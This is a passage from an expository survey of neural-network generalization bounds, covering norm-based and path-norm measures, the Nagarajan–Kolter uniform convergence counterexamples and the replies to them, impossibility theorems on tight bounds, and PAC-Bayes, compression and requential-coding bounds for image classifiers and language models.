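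One can also rescale a single hidden unit, multiplying its incoming weights by a factor *a* and dividing its outgoing weights by *a*. This can change the product of spectral norms. With *a* = 100, the spectral norm of the first matrix may become nearly 100 times larger, while that of the next matrix hardly shrinks because the other units' outgoing weights don't change.

The *path norm* does not have this defect. It is computed from the products of the weights along each path from an input to an output. The ℓ₁ path norm is the sum of the absolute values of these products, and the ℓ₂ path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Every path through the rescaled unit contains one incoming and one outgoing weight of that unit, so the factor *a* cancels. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that the path norm equals the smallest product of suitable layer norms that any rescaling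 of units can achieve.

The capacity bound for the ℓ₂ path norm also depends on width, the number of hidden units in each layer, and this dependence is unavoidable. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018) found that the ordinary path norm tracked the generalization gap well only in small networks. It proposed a norm based on a small set of paths whose weight products determine those of all the other paths. This norm tracked the gap more consistently as the networks grew.

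### Distance from initialization

Training starts from random weights, which already have a large norm in a wide network. Under a common initialization scheme, a layer with 262,144 units starts with a norm (the square root of the summed squared weights) of about 724. The starting point does not depend on the training set, so a bound can measure the weights from there instead of from zero. Only the size of the change made during training, called the *distance from initialization*, then adds to the complexity.

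With the reference matrices Mᵢ set to the initial weights, the spectral bound uses the distance from initialization, although its product still contains the norms of the full weight matrices. Rescaling the layers can also change this distance. Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten moves the weights far from initialization without changing the function.

| Measure | Rescaling two layers | Rescaling one unit | Zero before training? |
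|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | changes it | changes it | no |
| Product of spectral norms | no effect | can change it | no |
| Path norm | no effect | no effect | no |
| Distance from initialization | changes it | changes it | yes |

### Newer bounds and the networks they cover

In 2018, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir published a "size-independent" bound, proportional to √L times the product of the layers' *Frobenius norms* (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). Width affects the bound only through these norms. A matrix of rank r maps all inputs into an r-dimensional space. If it stretches all r directions equally, its Frobenius norm is √r times its spectral norm. Ten such layers, each with rank 10 and spectral norm 1, therefore contribute a factor of 100,000.

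Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, say that norm-based bounds usually exceed the generalization gap by orders of magnitude in dense networks, where every unit connects to all units of the next layer. For convolutional networks, where each unit connects to only a small patch of the previous layer, they cite 2023 results in which the bounds are nearly non-vacuous.

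Training tends to produce matrices of low rank, and Pinto and colleagues use this to keep rank factors from multiplying across layers in their bound. For networks of depth L, width h and rank r, trained on n examples, their bound grows as L·r·√(h/n), while the spectral bound grows as √(L³rh/n). Both bounds also contain the product of the layers' spectral norms. The new bound would be tighter when the rank is lower than the depth, but it has an extra factor C^L, where C is a constant. Pinto and colleagues believe this factor is an artefact of the proof. Ledent and colleagues put C at 11 or more, which makes the factor about 26 billion or more for ten layers.

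Ledent and colleagues avoid this factor by splitting each weight matrix in two. Their proof counts the parameters of the part containing the few directions that the matrix stretches strongly, and limits the norm of the part containing the many weak directions. The dividing line can differ between layers and can be chosen after training. For matrices of exactly low rank, the number of examples needed grows as width × rank × depth², compared with width² × depth² for parameter counting. At width 1,000, rank 10 and depth 10, this is 1 million instead of 100 million, before constants and logarithms, but still twenty times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. A network with three layers of width 500 and the same rank would need 45,000, so at best the bound is non-vacuous for small networks of very low rank.

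Low rank is also hard to combine with distance from initialization. A random initial matrix normally has full rank, so adding a low-rank change to it does not produce a low-rank matrix. Ledent and colleagues find that their bounds typically work better when they measure distance from zero rather than from the initial weights.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain values below 100 percent by combining path norm and distance from initialization, for networks with a single hidden layer. With one output, their measure is

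κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖

where wⱼ contains the incoming weights of hidden unit j, wⱼ⁰ their initial values, and vⱼ the unit's outgoing weight. The bound adds κ‖X‖/n to a term for the hidden units' initial responses to the training images, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying unit by unit can give a much smaller number than multiplying the norms of whole layers. If all m outgoing weights equal 1/√m and only one unit has moved, κ is √m times smaller than the product of the layer norms, which is a factor of 512 for 262,144 units.

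Lei and Xie trained such networks to tell 1s from 7s on 13,007 MNIST images, and aeroplanes from automobiles on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The largest network had about 268 million weights. With all constants included, their bound was the only one compared that stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks.

This is real progress, since the networks had about 20,000 times as many weights as examples, but the setting is narrow. The networks had one hidden layer and separated only two classes. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data, which helps keep the weights near their starting point. When the two classes are equally common, random guessing has an expected error of 50 percent, so a bound above that is still worse than guessing.

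## Proofs that uniform convergence and tight bounds can fail

A bound that explains generalization should fall as the training set grows. Bounds based on parameter counts fall slowly, but *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) found that bounds based on norms can rise. The paper also constructs learning problems in which uniform convergence guarantees almost nothing, even for the smallest class of models that could support a bound.

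### Norm bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth five and width 1,024 on MNIST, using training sets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1 and stopped training when 99 percent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule makes networks trained on different amounts of data comparable. It also means that using a margin threshold of γ = 10 in the bounds adds at most one percentage point to them.

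Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. But the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Together, these terms outgrew the √n that the bounds divide by, so the spectrally normalized margin bound and the related PAC-Bayes bound both grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

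Other training settings gave milder results. The table converts the measured rates into the effect of having sixteen times as much data.

| Network | Test error is multiplied by | Norm bounds are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Depth five, batch size 1 | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| Depth five, batch size 32 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.38 | 0.83 |

With larger batches, the bounds fell, but more slowly than the test error. At batch size 1, the bounds also grew for networks of width 128 and 2,000, so changing the width did not help.

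With 16,384 training examples, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error rose slightly. Selecting networks by these bounds would therefore have favored those with higher test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make the weight updates noisier, which moves the weights further from their starting point.

Measuring distance from a different fixed point would not fix these bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on two independently drawn training sets. The distance between the two trained networks also grew with n, so no fixed point could stay close to both. Even training on the same set in two different orders produced weights that were further apart when the set was larger. Yet all the networks on the straight line between two such results had the same test error. The weights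 had apparently moved a long way in directions that hardly matter for prediction, and the norms include all of this movement.

The bounds still grew as n^0.48 when γ was set to the median margin. That choice adds 50 percentage points to the bound on test error, because half of the training examples fall below the threshold and count as errors. The distance from initialization and the product of spectral norms also increased with n when the training loss was squared error, so the growth is not specific to cross-entropy, under which the weights can keep growing forever.

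### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Theorists responded to the random-label experiment by studying smaller classes that contain only the models training produces on realistic data. Nagarajan and Kolter make this class as small as possible. Since a bound may fail with probability δ, they allow any collection of training sets with total probability at most δ to be left out. The class then contains only the models that training produces from the remaining sets. Nagarajan notes that uniform convergence over any smaller class would no longer imply a bound on the generalization gap.

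The tightest possible uniform convergence bound is then the largest difference between test error and training error for any model in this class on any of the remaining training sets, including sets the model was not trained on. The bound is therefore small only if every model in the class does about as well on each of these sets as it does on new data.

The counterexample is a linear classifier. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts:

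- The signal x₁ has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It determines the label completely.
- The noise x₂ has D coordinates, where D is much larger than n. Each is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of x₂ is about 32. It has nothing to do with the label.

Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step to increase y times the score on every training example. This gives signal weights w₁ = 2nu and noise weights w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ, the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

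On a new example, the signal contributes 2n · 2 · ‖u‖² = 4 to the margin. The new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to w₂, so its contribution has a typical size of only 32√(n/D). If D is 10,000 times n, this is 0.32, and the classifier errs only if the noise contribution falls more than twelve standard deviations below its mean, so the test error is practically zero.

On a training example, the signal again contributes 4. But the example's own noise vector is one of the terms of w₂, so it contributes its squared length, about 32. The margin is therefore about 36, and the training error is also zero.

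Let S′ be the training set S with the sign of every noise coordinate reversed and the signals and labels unchanged. For the classifier trained on S, each signal in S′ still contributes 4 to the margin, but each example's own noise now contributes −32. The margin is about −28, so the classifier gets every example in S′ wrong. But S′ was exactly as likely to be drawn as S, because Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero.

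One might hope to put these reversed datasets into the ignored collection. The difficulty is that each classifier has a different bad dataset, while the ignored collection has to be the same for all classifiers. Draw S at random and consider what could go wrong for the argument:

1. S is in the ignored collection. This has probability at most δ.
2. S′ is in the ignored collection. This also has probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
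3. The classifier trained on S has a test error above some small ε. For large enough D, this has probability at most δ.
4. The classifier gets at least one example in S′ right. For large enough D, this too has probability at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − 4δ, none of these happens. This probability is positive if δ is below 1/4, so such an S exists whichever collection we ignore. Its classifier has a test error of at most ε but an error of 100 percent on S′, which is outside the ignored collection. The tightest uniform convergence bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, although the true gap is at most ε.

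The ordinary margin bound for linear classifiers also fails here. The learned weight vector is about 6√n long, which cancels the √n in the bound's denominator. With inputs of length 5.7 and margins of 36, the main term is about 190 percent for every n. The theorem shows that even a more precise description of the learned weights would not bring a uniform convergence bound close to the true gap. The same argument covers bounds that assign each model its own value, such as the length of its weight vector divided by √n.

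### Two spheres and the limits of the result

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network trained in the standard way to tell which of two spheres an input was on. The spheres were centred on the origin in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units, and the training sets contained about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

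Nagarajan and Kolter made the bad dataset by moving every training input to the nearest point on the other sphere and changing its label to match. Since the inputs are spread uniformly over both spheres, the new dataset has the same distribution as the original. The trained network misclassified all of it, even when trained on about 60,000 examples. Plots showed that the decision boundary bent far enough near a training input to put the nearest point on the other sphere in the same class, which explains the errors. Near random test inputs, the boundary usually ran between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions around the training data. Such distortions rarely affect new examples, but they make uniform convergence fail.

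The effect depends on the setting. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the moved training data perfectly, so the proof no longer applied. The effect also weakens when the training set becomes too large for the network. With the constants in the proof, the linear example needs an extreme number of noise coordinates, about 13 million for 1,000 training examples (for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01). Each proof also needs a transformation that makes a dataset bad without changing its distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter have such transformations for Gaussian noise and for spheres, but not for photographs or handwritten digits. Their results also don't rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

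A more basic limitation is that the theorem is about *two-sided* bounds, which limit both how far the test error can exceed the training error and how far it can fall below it. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) points out that the failure occurs in the harmless direction, where a good classifier has high error on an unlucky dataset. To guarantee that a trained model is good, it is enough to show that bad models are unlikely to have low training error, and the example contains no bad models that do.

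Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to one-sided uniform convergence, but they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. In the linear case, a one-sided bound would be small because every classifier in the pruned class has a small test error, but proving the bound that way requires already knowing the test errors it was supposed to limit.

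### Replies in defence of uniform convergence

If distortions around the training data make the bounds fail, one could analyse a similar model without them. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter mention this approach but object that a bound for the modified classifier would not fully explain why the original one generalizes.

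Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, make such substitutes the basis of a method. They compare the trained model h with a *surrogate* q, which may be random and need not be computable in practice. For any q, one can write

test(h) − train(h) = [test(h) − test(q)] + [test(q) − train(q)] + [train(q) − train(h)]

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket. The other two measure how much the surrogate differs from the real model on new data and on the training data, and they need separate arguments. If q equals h, the middle bracket is the original problem. If q ignores the training data, the middle bracket averages to zero, but the whole difficulty is then in bounding the other two.

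Negrea and colleagues test the method on an example modelled on the reversed datasets. The inputs are strings of, say, 100 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learner classifies every string correctly except the exact opposites of the training inputs, which it gets wrong unless they are also in the training set. Its test error is negligible because these opposites are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. But flipping all the bits and labels in the training set produces an equally likely dataset on which the learner almost always gets every example wrong, so uniform convergence fails for the learner itself. The surrogate ignores the first k bits of each training input and replaces them with new random bits for every prediction, so it almost never errs on a particular opposite string. With 1,000 training examples and k = 20, their theorem limits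 the original learner's expected generalization gap to about 1.4 percentage points.

Their other example is linear regression with noisy labels and more features than training examples. Many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, or *interpolate* it, and the learner picks the shortest one. Under certain conditions on the features, its expected squared error on new data approaches the noise level, the lowest possible value. Researchers call this *benign overfitting* because fitting the noise does no lasting harm to the model's predictions. Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence cannot give a bound approaching this value for any class that contains the learned model with probability above 2/3. Their surrogate is the shortest weight vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. Uniform convergence works for the surrogate, and adding the other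 two bracketed terms recovers the correct limit.

This shows that uniform convergence can be part of a proof even where it fails on its own. The surrogate is less useful for an actual image classifier, since removing the noise from labels requires knowing the true ones. In the regression example, it also gives a new interpretation of a known result rather than a stronger result. The corrected version of the paper needs the same conditions on the features as the earlier analysis by Bartlett and others.

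*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) responds to Nagarajan and Kolter by changing the class of predictors that the bound covers instead of the model. It also responds to Mikhail Belkin, who had said there was "no reason" that bounds tight enough to explain interpolation should exist. In the paper's linear regression problem, uniform convergence over all predictors up to a given norm cannot show any learning, and no ordinary uniform convergence bound can show that the error approaches the lowest possible value. But a bound that covers only the low-norm predictors that fit the training data perfectly can show this.

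This restriction avoids the problem with the reversed datasets. The linear classifier trained on S gets everything in S′ wrong, so the bound can exclude it when S′ is the training set. Interpolating models have zero training error, so their test error can differ from it only by being higher, which is the direction that matters. The bound also covers predictors whose norm is low but not minimal, including solutions that the learner did not pick. In 2021, Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro extended the approach to more general classes of interpolating models with Gaussian inputs.

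In essays published in 2026, LawrenceC concluded that the attempt to explain deep learning through generalization bounds had failed. The MNIST measurements support this conclusion for the norm bounds of 2017 and 2018, which did not reliably fall with more data. The theorem alone does not justify extending it to uniform convergence in general, because surrogates and interpolating classes get around the counterexamples. Both approaches work in problems where the mathematician specifies the distribution of the data, and often the source of the noise, but neither gives a small bound for an ordinary deep network trained on images.

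### Bounds that depend only on the trained model

The replies use knowledge about the data. Bartlett and Long prove that some such knowledge is necessary for linear regression with noisy labels. Their result also avoids the two-sidedness problem, because it concerns guarantees of *good* predictions, whether or not they come from uniform convergence.

Bartlett and Long consider a learner that picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data. They study bounds on its excess error, which is the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest possible error. Each bound is computed from the learned weight vector, the number of examples n and the allowed failure probability δ. The bound must hold for a broad set of distributions, and it must not get much worse when the training set grows by up to a factor of two. Bartlett and Long construct ordinary-looking distributions, with Gaussian inputs,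 on which the excess error is at most a constant divided by √n. For most values of n, the bound nevertheless stays above a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same learned models. In the bad situation, all training and test examples come from a pool of 2,000 inputs drawn in advance, with fresh noise in each example's label. About 1,386 random draws from the pool yield a training set with roughly 1,000 distinct inputs, of which about 693 occur exactly once. The learner reproduces the single noisy label it saw for each of these 693 inputs. Because they make up about a third of the pool, its mistakes on them recur in testing and keep its error well above the minimum.

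In the good situation, no input repeats. The inputs have so many dimensions that a test input almost never resembles a training input, so fitting the noise does no harm. Each label is an average of one or more noisy values, with the number of values chosen to imitate the repeats in the bad situation.

The shortest interpolating vector depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label of each. These have the same distribution in both situations, so the learned weights do too. A bound that depends only on the weights and the number of examples therefore cannot distinguish the two situations. It must be large in the bad situation to be valid, so it is also large in the good one.

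The results for interpolating classes do not contradict this, because their proofs assume a distribution that excludes the bad situation. A bound that uses the training set could also distinguish the two by checking for repeated inputs. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a bound that uses both the trained model and the training data could always be tight.

### When no bound can be tight everywhere

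Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a negative result about tight generalization bounds for classification. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true test error, with high probability, for every learning algorithm and every distribution. The bound may depend on the training set, the trained model and the hypothesis class, but not on how the algorithm chose the model. They consider only distributions that some function in the class labels without error, to make the negative result stronger.

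Suppose the class has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples. Then every such estimate of the test error misses by about 12.5 percentage points or more in a large share of cases. The reason is similar to that of Bartlett and Long. Take d inputs that the class can label in all possible ways, and pick the true labeling at random. A training set of d/2 examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. The same trained model can then arise in two ways:

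- The algorithm always returns one favourite function if it fits the training data, and this function happens to be the true labeling. The test error is zero.
- The algorithm picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so the test error is about 25 percent or more.

The model and the training set look the same in both cases, so the estimate is the same. The correct value is zero in one case and 25 percent in the other, so the estimate must be off by at least 12.5 points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that every estimator misses by about this much at least half of the time in one case or the other. A valid upper bound must cover the random choice, so it is loose for the favourite function.

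The argument from random labels did not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, but Gastpar and colleagues argue that these bounds cannot be tight for all algorithms and distributions at once. They think this result applies to bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, spectral norms, path norms and sharpness, and to some compression bounds, but they acknowledge that others may classify these bounds differently.

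How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how much one cares about all labelings. Gastpar and colleagues stress that it applies to ordinary inputs, such as a pool of CIFAR or MNIST pictures, when the number of examples drawn is half the number of pictures in the pool. But nearly all possible labelings of those pictures follow no pattern, and nobody trains networks to learn them. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for a network trained by stochastic gradient descent on true labels. They add that one might reasonably not need uniform tightness, since users can check whether a bound is tight for their own network.

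They also use "overparameterized" in an unusual sense, to mean that no algorithm can learn every distribution in a given collection from n examples, regardless of the number of parameters. Someone who believes natural data come from a smaller, learnable collection can reject this premise.

Knowing the algorithm sometimes helps. If an algorithm always returns the same function, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the training error is an excellent estimate of the test error. But for algorithms that learn something, Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well any bound can estimate its error across all distributions.

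Parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd, illustrate the trade-off. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity function has a test error of either 0 or 50 percent. Suppose the learner returns a function from a certain set whenever one fits the data. If the true function is in this set, the learner may do very well. But a function outside the set can produce the same training labels, and then the learner returns the same answer and is wrong half of the time. Even someone who knows the algorithm completely cannot tell which case has occurred.

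For deterministic learners of this kind with at least six training examples, any estimate misses the true error by 25 percentage points or more at least 32 percent of the time. For a related problem with eleven possible labels, the test error is either 0 or about 91 percent, and any estimate comes within 45 points of it at most 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip between the two values. The problem is artificial, but Gastpar and colleagues note that neural networks can represent parity functions and some specially designed ones can learn them by gradient descent.

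They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models either state the distributions for which the bound is meant to be tight or describe the algorithm in enough detail to rule out the trade-off. Without either, the bound may still be valid everywhere, but it will be loose for some algorithms and distributions.

### Stability as a sufficient condition

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a bound can be tight when the algorithm and the family of distributions are fixed. It requires the bound to be tight only for most distributions in the family.

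Even this is sometimes impossible. For any class with a large VC dimension d, Gastpar and colleagues find a set of functions and a family of distributions with the following property. If an algorithm returns a function from this set whenever one fits the data, every estimate of its test error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/6. However, the theorem applies only to training sets of at most √d/10 examples. The largest VC dimension that Dziugaite and Roy calculated for their MNIST networks was an upper limit of 187 million. For that value of d, the theorem covers about 1,370 examples, but the networks were trained on 55,000. Gastpar and colleagues list training sets between √d and d, the range that includes these networks, as an open problem.

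The sequel also shows that a tight bound does exist if the algorithm is sufficiently *stable* on the given distributions, meaning that removing several training examples changes its loss only slightly. Unlike uniform stability, this property could in principle hold for a network trained on true labels but not for one trained on random labels.

Gastpar and colleagues also relate whether a tight bound exists to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss, which measures how uncertain the test error remains once the training set is known. This uncertainty is large in the parity example because the same training set is compatible with test errors of 0 and 50 percent. It could be small for networks trained on photographs, but showing this would require evidence about photographs and gradient descent, which the VC dimension and the number of weights do not provide.

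## Bounds that are not vacuous: PAC-Bayes, compression and held-out data

The impossibility results do not rule out bounds that are small for particular networks on particular data. Researchers have found such bounds by adding noise to the weights, compressing the network, or holding out part of the data.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound covers the average error of many networks instead of the error of one. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution P over functions, called the *prior*. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, the *posterior*, which normally favours functions that fit the data. To make a prediction, one draws a function at random from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard theorem, which goes back to David McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

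E_Q[test(h)] ≤ E_Q[train(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

where E_Q is the average over functions h drawn from Q. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q(h)/P(h))], measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is zero when the two are the same and large when Q favours functions that P considered very unlikely. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The theorem holds even if the prior was a bad guess, but the divergence is then large. The posterior need not come from Bayes' rule.

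For neural networks, P and Q are usually Gaussian distributions over the weights. If P is centred on the initial weights w₀, Q is centred on the trained weights w, and both have noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). A weight that training did not move adds nothing, so a network with many weights can still have a small divergence. More noise also lowers the divergence, but too much raises the average training error. The bound is therefore small when the training error stays low under noise that is large compared with the distance training moved the weights.

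In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. They used the six MNIST networks for which the VC bound is thousands of percent. After ordinary training, they ran a second optimization that adjusted the centre of Q and the noise on each weight to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound itself. The resulting bounds were 16 to 22 percent, for noisy networks with test errors of about 3 percent.

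The network with a single layer of 600 hidden units had a divergence of about 5,100 nats, or 0.011 nats per weight, compared with 22.2 nats per weight from counting all settings of 32-bit weights. With the 5,100-nat divergence, the formula above gives a bound of about 24 percent. Dziugaite and Roy got 16 percent from a sharper version that compares training and test error by their relative entropy instead of their difference. When they trained the same architecture on coin-flip labels, the divergence was about 40 times larger and the bound rose above 100 percent.

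These bounds were still at least about five times the true error, and the largest network had the highest bound although its test error was no worse than the others'. The bounds also apply only to the noisy networks, which made more mistakes than the originals.

### From a short description to a guarantee

A compression bound uses a prior that favours functions with short descriptions. Before seeing the data, one fixes a decoder, which is a program that turns strings of bits into functions. No valid string may be the beginning of another. Let L(h) be the number of bits in the string for h. The bound then follows in three steps:

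1. Give each function the prior probability P(h) = 2^(−L(h)). By a result called Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 1.
2. Let the posterior put all its probability on the one function h that training produced. The divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), which equals L(h) · ln 2.
3. With a single function there is nothing to average, so the union bound with unequal weights is enough, and ln(1/δ) replaces the slightly larger term ln(2√n/δ).

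With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that has a description therefore satisfies

test(h) ≤ train(h) + √( (L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Suppose we want to certify a gap of at most 0.25 from 50,000 examples with δ = 0.05. The expression under the root can be at most 0.0625, so L(h) · ln 2 + 3.0 can be at most 6,250. This limits the description to about 9,000 bits, or 1.1 kilobytes, enough for 281 weights of 32 bits each. The small Inception network takes about 53 million bits in that format, so we would have to compress it nearly 6,000-fold. For a gap of at most 0.1, the limit is only 180 bytes.

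The length of the shortest possible description of a function is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which no algorithm can compute in general. As Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) explain in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, the length of any description that someone finds is an upper limit on it and gives a valid bound. With the code that Lamb and colleagues use, requiring that no description be the beginning of another adds only about 20 bits to a 9,000-bit file.

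The compression bound can be smaller for true labels than for random ones, whereas a bound based on the hypothesis class is the same for both. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten categories, and each function produces only one of them, so nearly all of these labelings need a description of about 166,000 bits or more. For a network that fits such labels, the bound on the error rate is at least 107 percent. If the true labels follow a pattern, a much shorter description may be enough, even with the same architecture.

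Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* builds on this to argue that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, which are decades old, can account for fitting noise perfectly, generalizing well with more parameters than examples, and double descent. Wilson argues that much simpler models also behave in these ways, although they are often presented as peculiarities of neural networks that classical theory cannot explain. The key idea is a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for simple solutions within a very flexible class, rather than a hard limit on the class. One example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's order. It can pass through any set of noisy points, but if a straight line fits the data, the penalty leads to something close to a straight line.

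Including functions that fit noise in a class therefore need not weaken the guarantee for a simple function. But the theorem doesn't show that trained networks have short descriptions, and this has to be tested by experiment. It also doesn't explain why gradient descent would find networks with short descriptions.

### Compressing image classifiers

Rounding the weights of a trained network still leaves it far larger than one kilobyte. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues made the network easier to compress by training it in a random subspace, where the weights are w = w₀ + Az. The initial weights w₀ and the matrix A come from a random number generator with a known seed, so the decoder can recreate them. Training changes only z, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The method then rounds these numbers to a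 few levels and gives the most common levels the shortest codes. At three bits per number, for example, 3,000 numbers would use up the 9,000-bit budget.

*Escaping Parameter Space* by Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) includes a comparison in which this gave a bound of 11.6 percent on MNIST for a network with about 1 percent test error. An earlier compression bound for the same architecture was about 46 percent. The bound was about 58 percent on CIFAR-10 and 94.6 percent on CIFAR-100, where guessing has an error of 99 percent. The bounds are therefore non-vacuous on all three data sets, though only barely on CIFAR-100.

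### Language models

Language models predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Their usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, but the bound needs one. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed the model's prediction with a small share of uniform guessing, so that every token's probability stays above a fixed minimum.

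The tokens of a text also depend on one another, and treating each document as a single example leaves few examples. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues proved a bound that treats each token as a data point. Training sets have billions of tokens, so the model's description can be far longer than a kilobyte. This kind of bound limits the expected loss on a newly drawn next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text, which is not quite the same as the loss on new documents.

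Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) improved the bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. In the simplified form given by Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) in *Requential Coding*, it is

test loss ≤ training loss + C · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √C

Here V is the number of different tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. C is the sum of the model's description length in nats and a small confidence term, divided by the number of training tokens D. The test loss on the left is for the model with uniform guessing mixed into its predictions.

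A "compute-optimal" model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb for allocating a training budget. Finzi and colleagues rounded each weight to four bits to describe their models, so C is about 4 · ln 2 / 20, or 0.14 nats per token. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, C · ln V is 1.5 nats and √(2C) adds another 0.5. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is not vacuous. But these terms don't shrink as models grow if the number of bits per weight is fixed. To argue that the gap would vanish with scale, Finzi and colleagues had to rely on an estimate of description length that does not correspond to an actual code.

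### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues supply such a code by describing how a model was trained instead of listing its weights. An older method, *prequential coding*, also does this by sending the whole training text in compressed form so that the receiver can repeat the training. This code is very long because it specifies every unpredictable detail of the text, including those from which the model learned nothing. For models with 100 million parameters, it was longer than a list of the weights at 32 bits each.

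In requential coding, the model to be described, called the student, trains on text that it generates itself. A second model, the teacher, trains on real data and selects which of the student's texts the student learns from. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed.
2. The teacher accepts one of them by a rule that makes the accepted batch look exactly like a random sample from the teacher. In the simplest version, the chance of accepting a candidate is proportional to its probability under the teacher divided by its probability under the student.
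3. The code records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch.

A receiver with the same initial student and the same seed can regenerate each accepted batch from its number and repeat the training exactly, without the teacher or the real data. If teacher and student agree completely, the first candidate is accepted, and its number takes only a few bits. In general, a step takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead that Qiu and colleagues bound explicitly, so the code grows more when the two models disagree more.

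In the experiments, this divergence was roughly the student's loss minus the teacher's, so the code length is about the area between their loss curves. For example, if a student's loss averages 0.05 bits per token more than its teacher's over two billion tokens, its code is 100 million bits long, which is one bit per parameter for a model with 100 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues report rates near this value for compute-optimal models. At one bit per parameter, the two terms that came to 2.0 nats with four-bit weights come to about 0.6.

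Nobody could produce the code at this scale, because the search takes about 2^KL candidates per step, or 2^25,000 for a batch of 500,000 tokens in the same illustration. But the bound only requires that the code exist, so Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution, and calculate how long the code would be. They estimate that random variation changes the total length by less than 1 percent. The calculation takes about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training.

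For compute-optimal models, the requential bound was lower than the bound from an idealized version of the four-bit method, in which rounding the weights does no harm. The requential bound also fell as the models grew, because larger models have a lower training loss and a smaller C. C shrinks because the code grows more slowly than the parameter count, while the number of training tokens grows in step with it.

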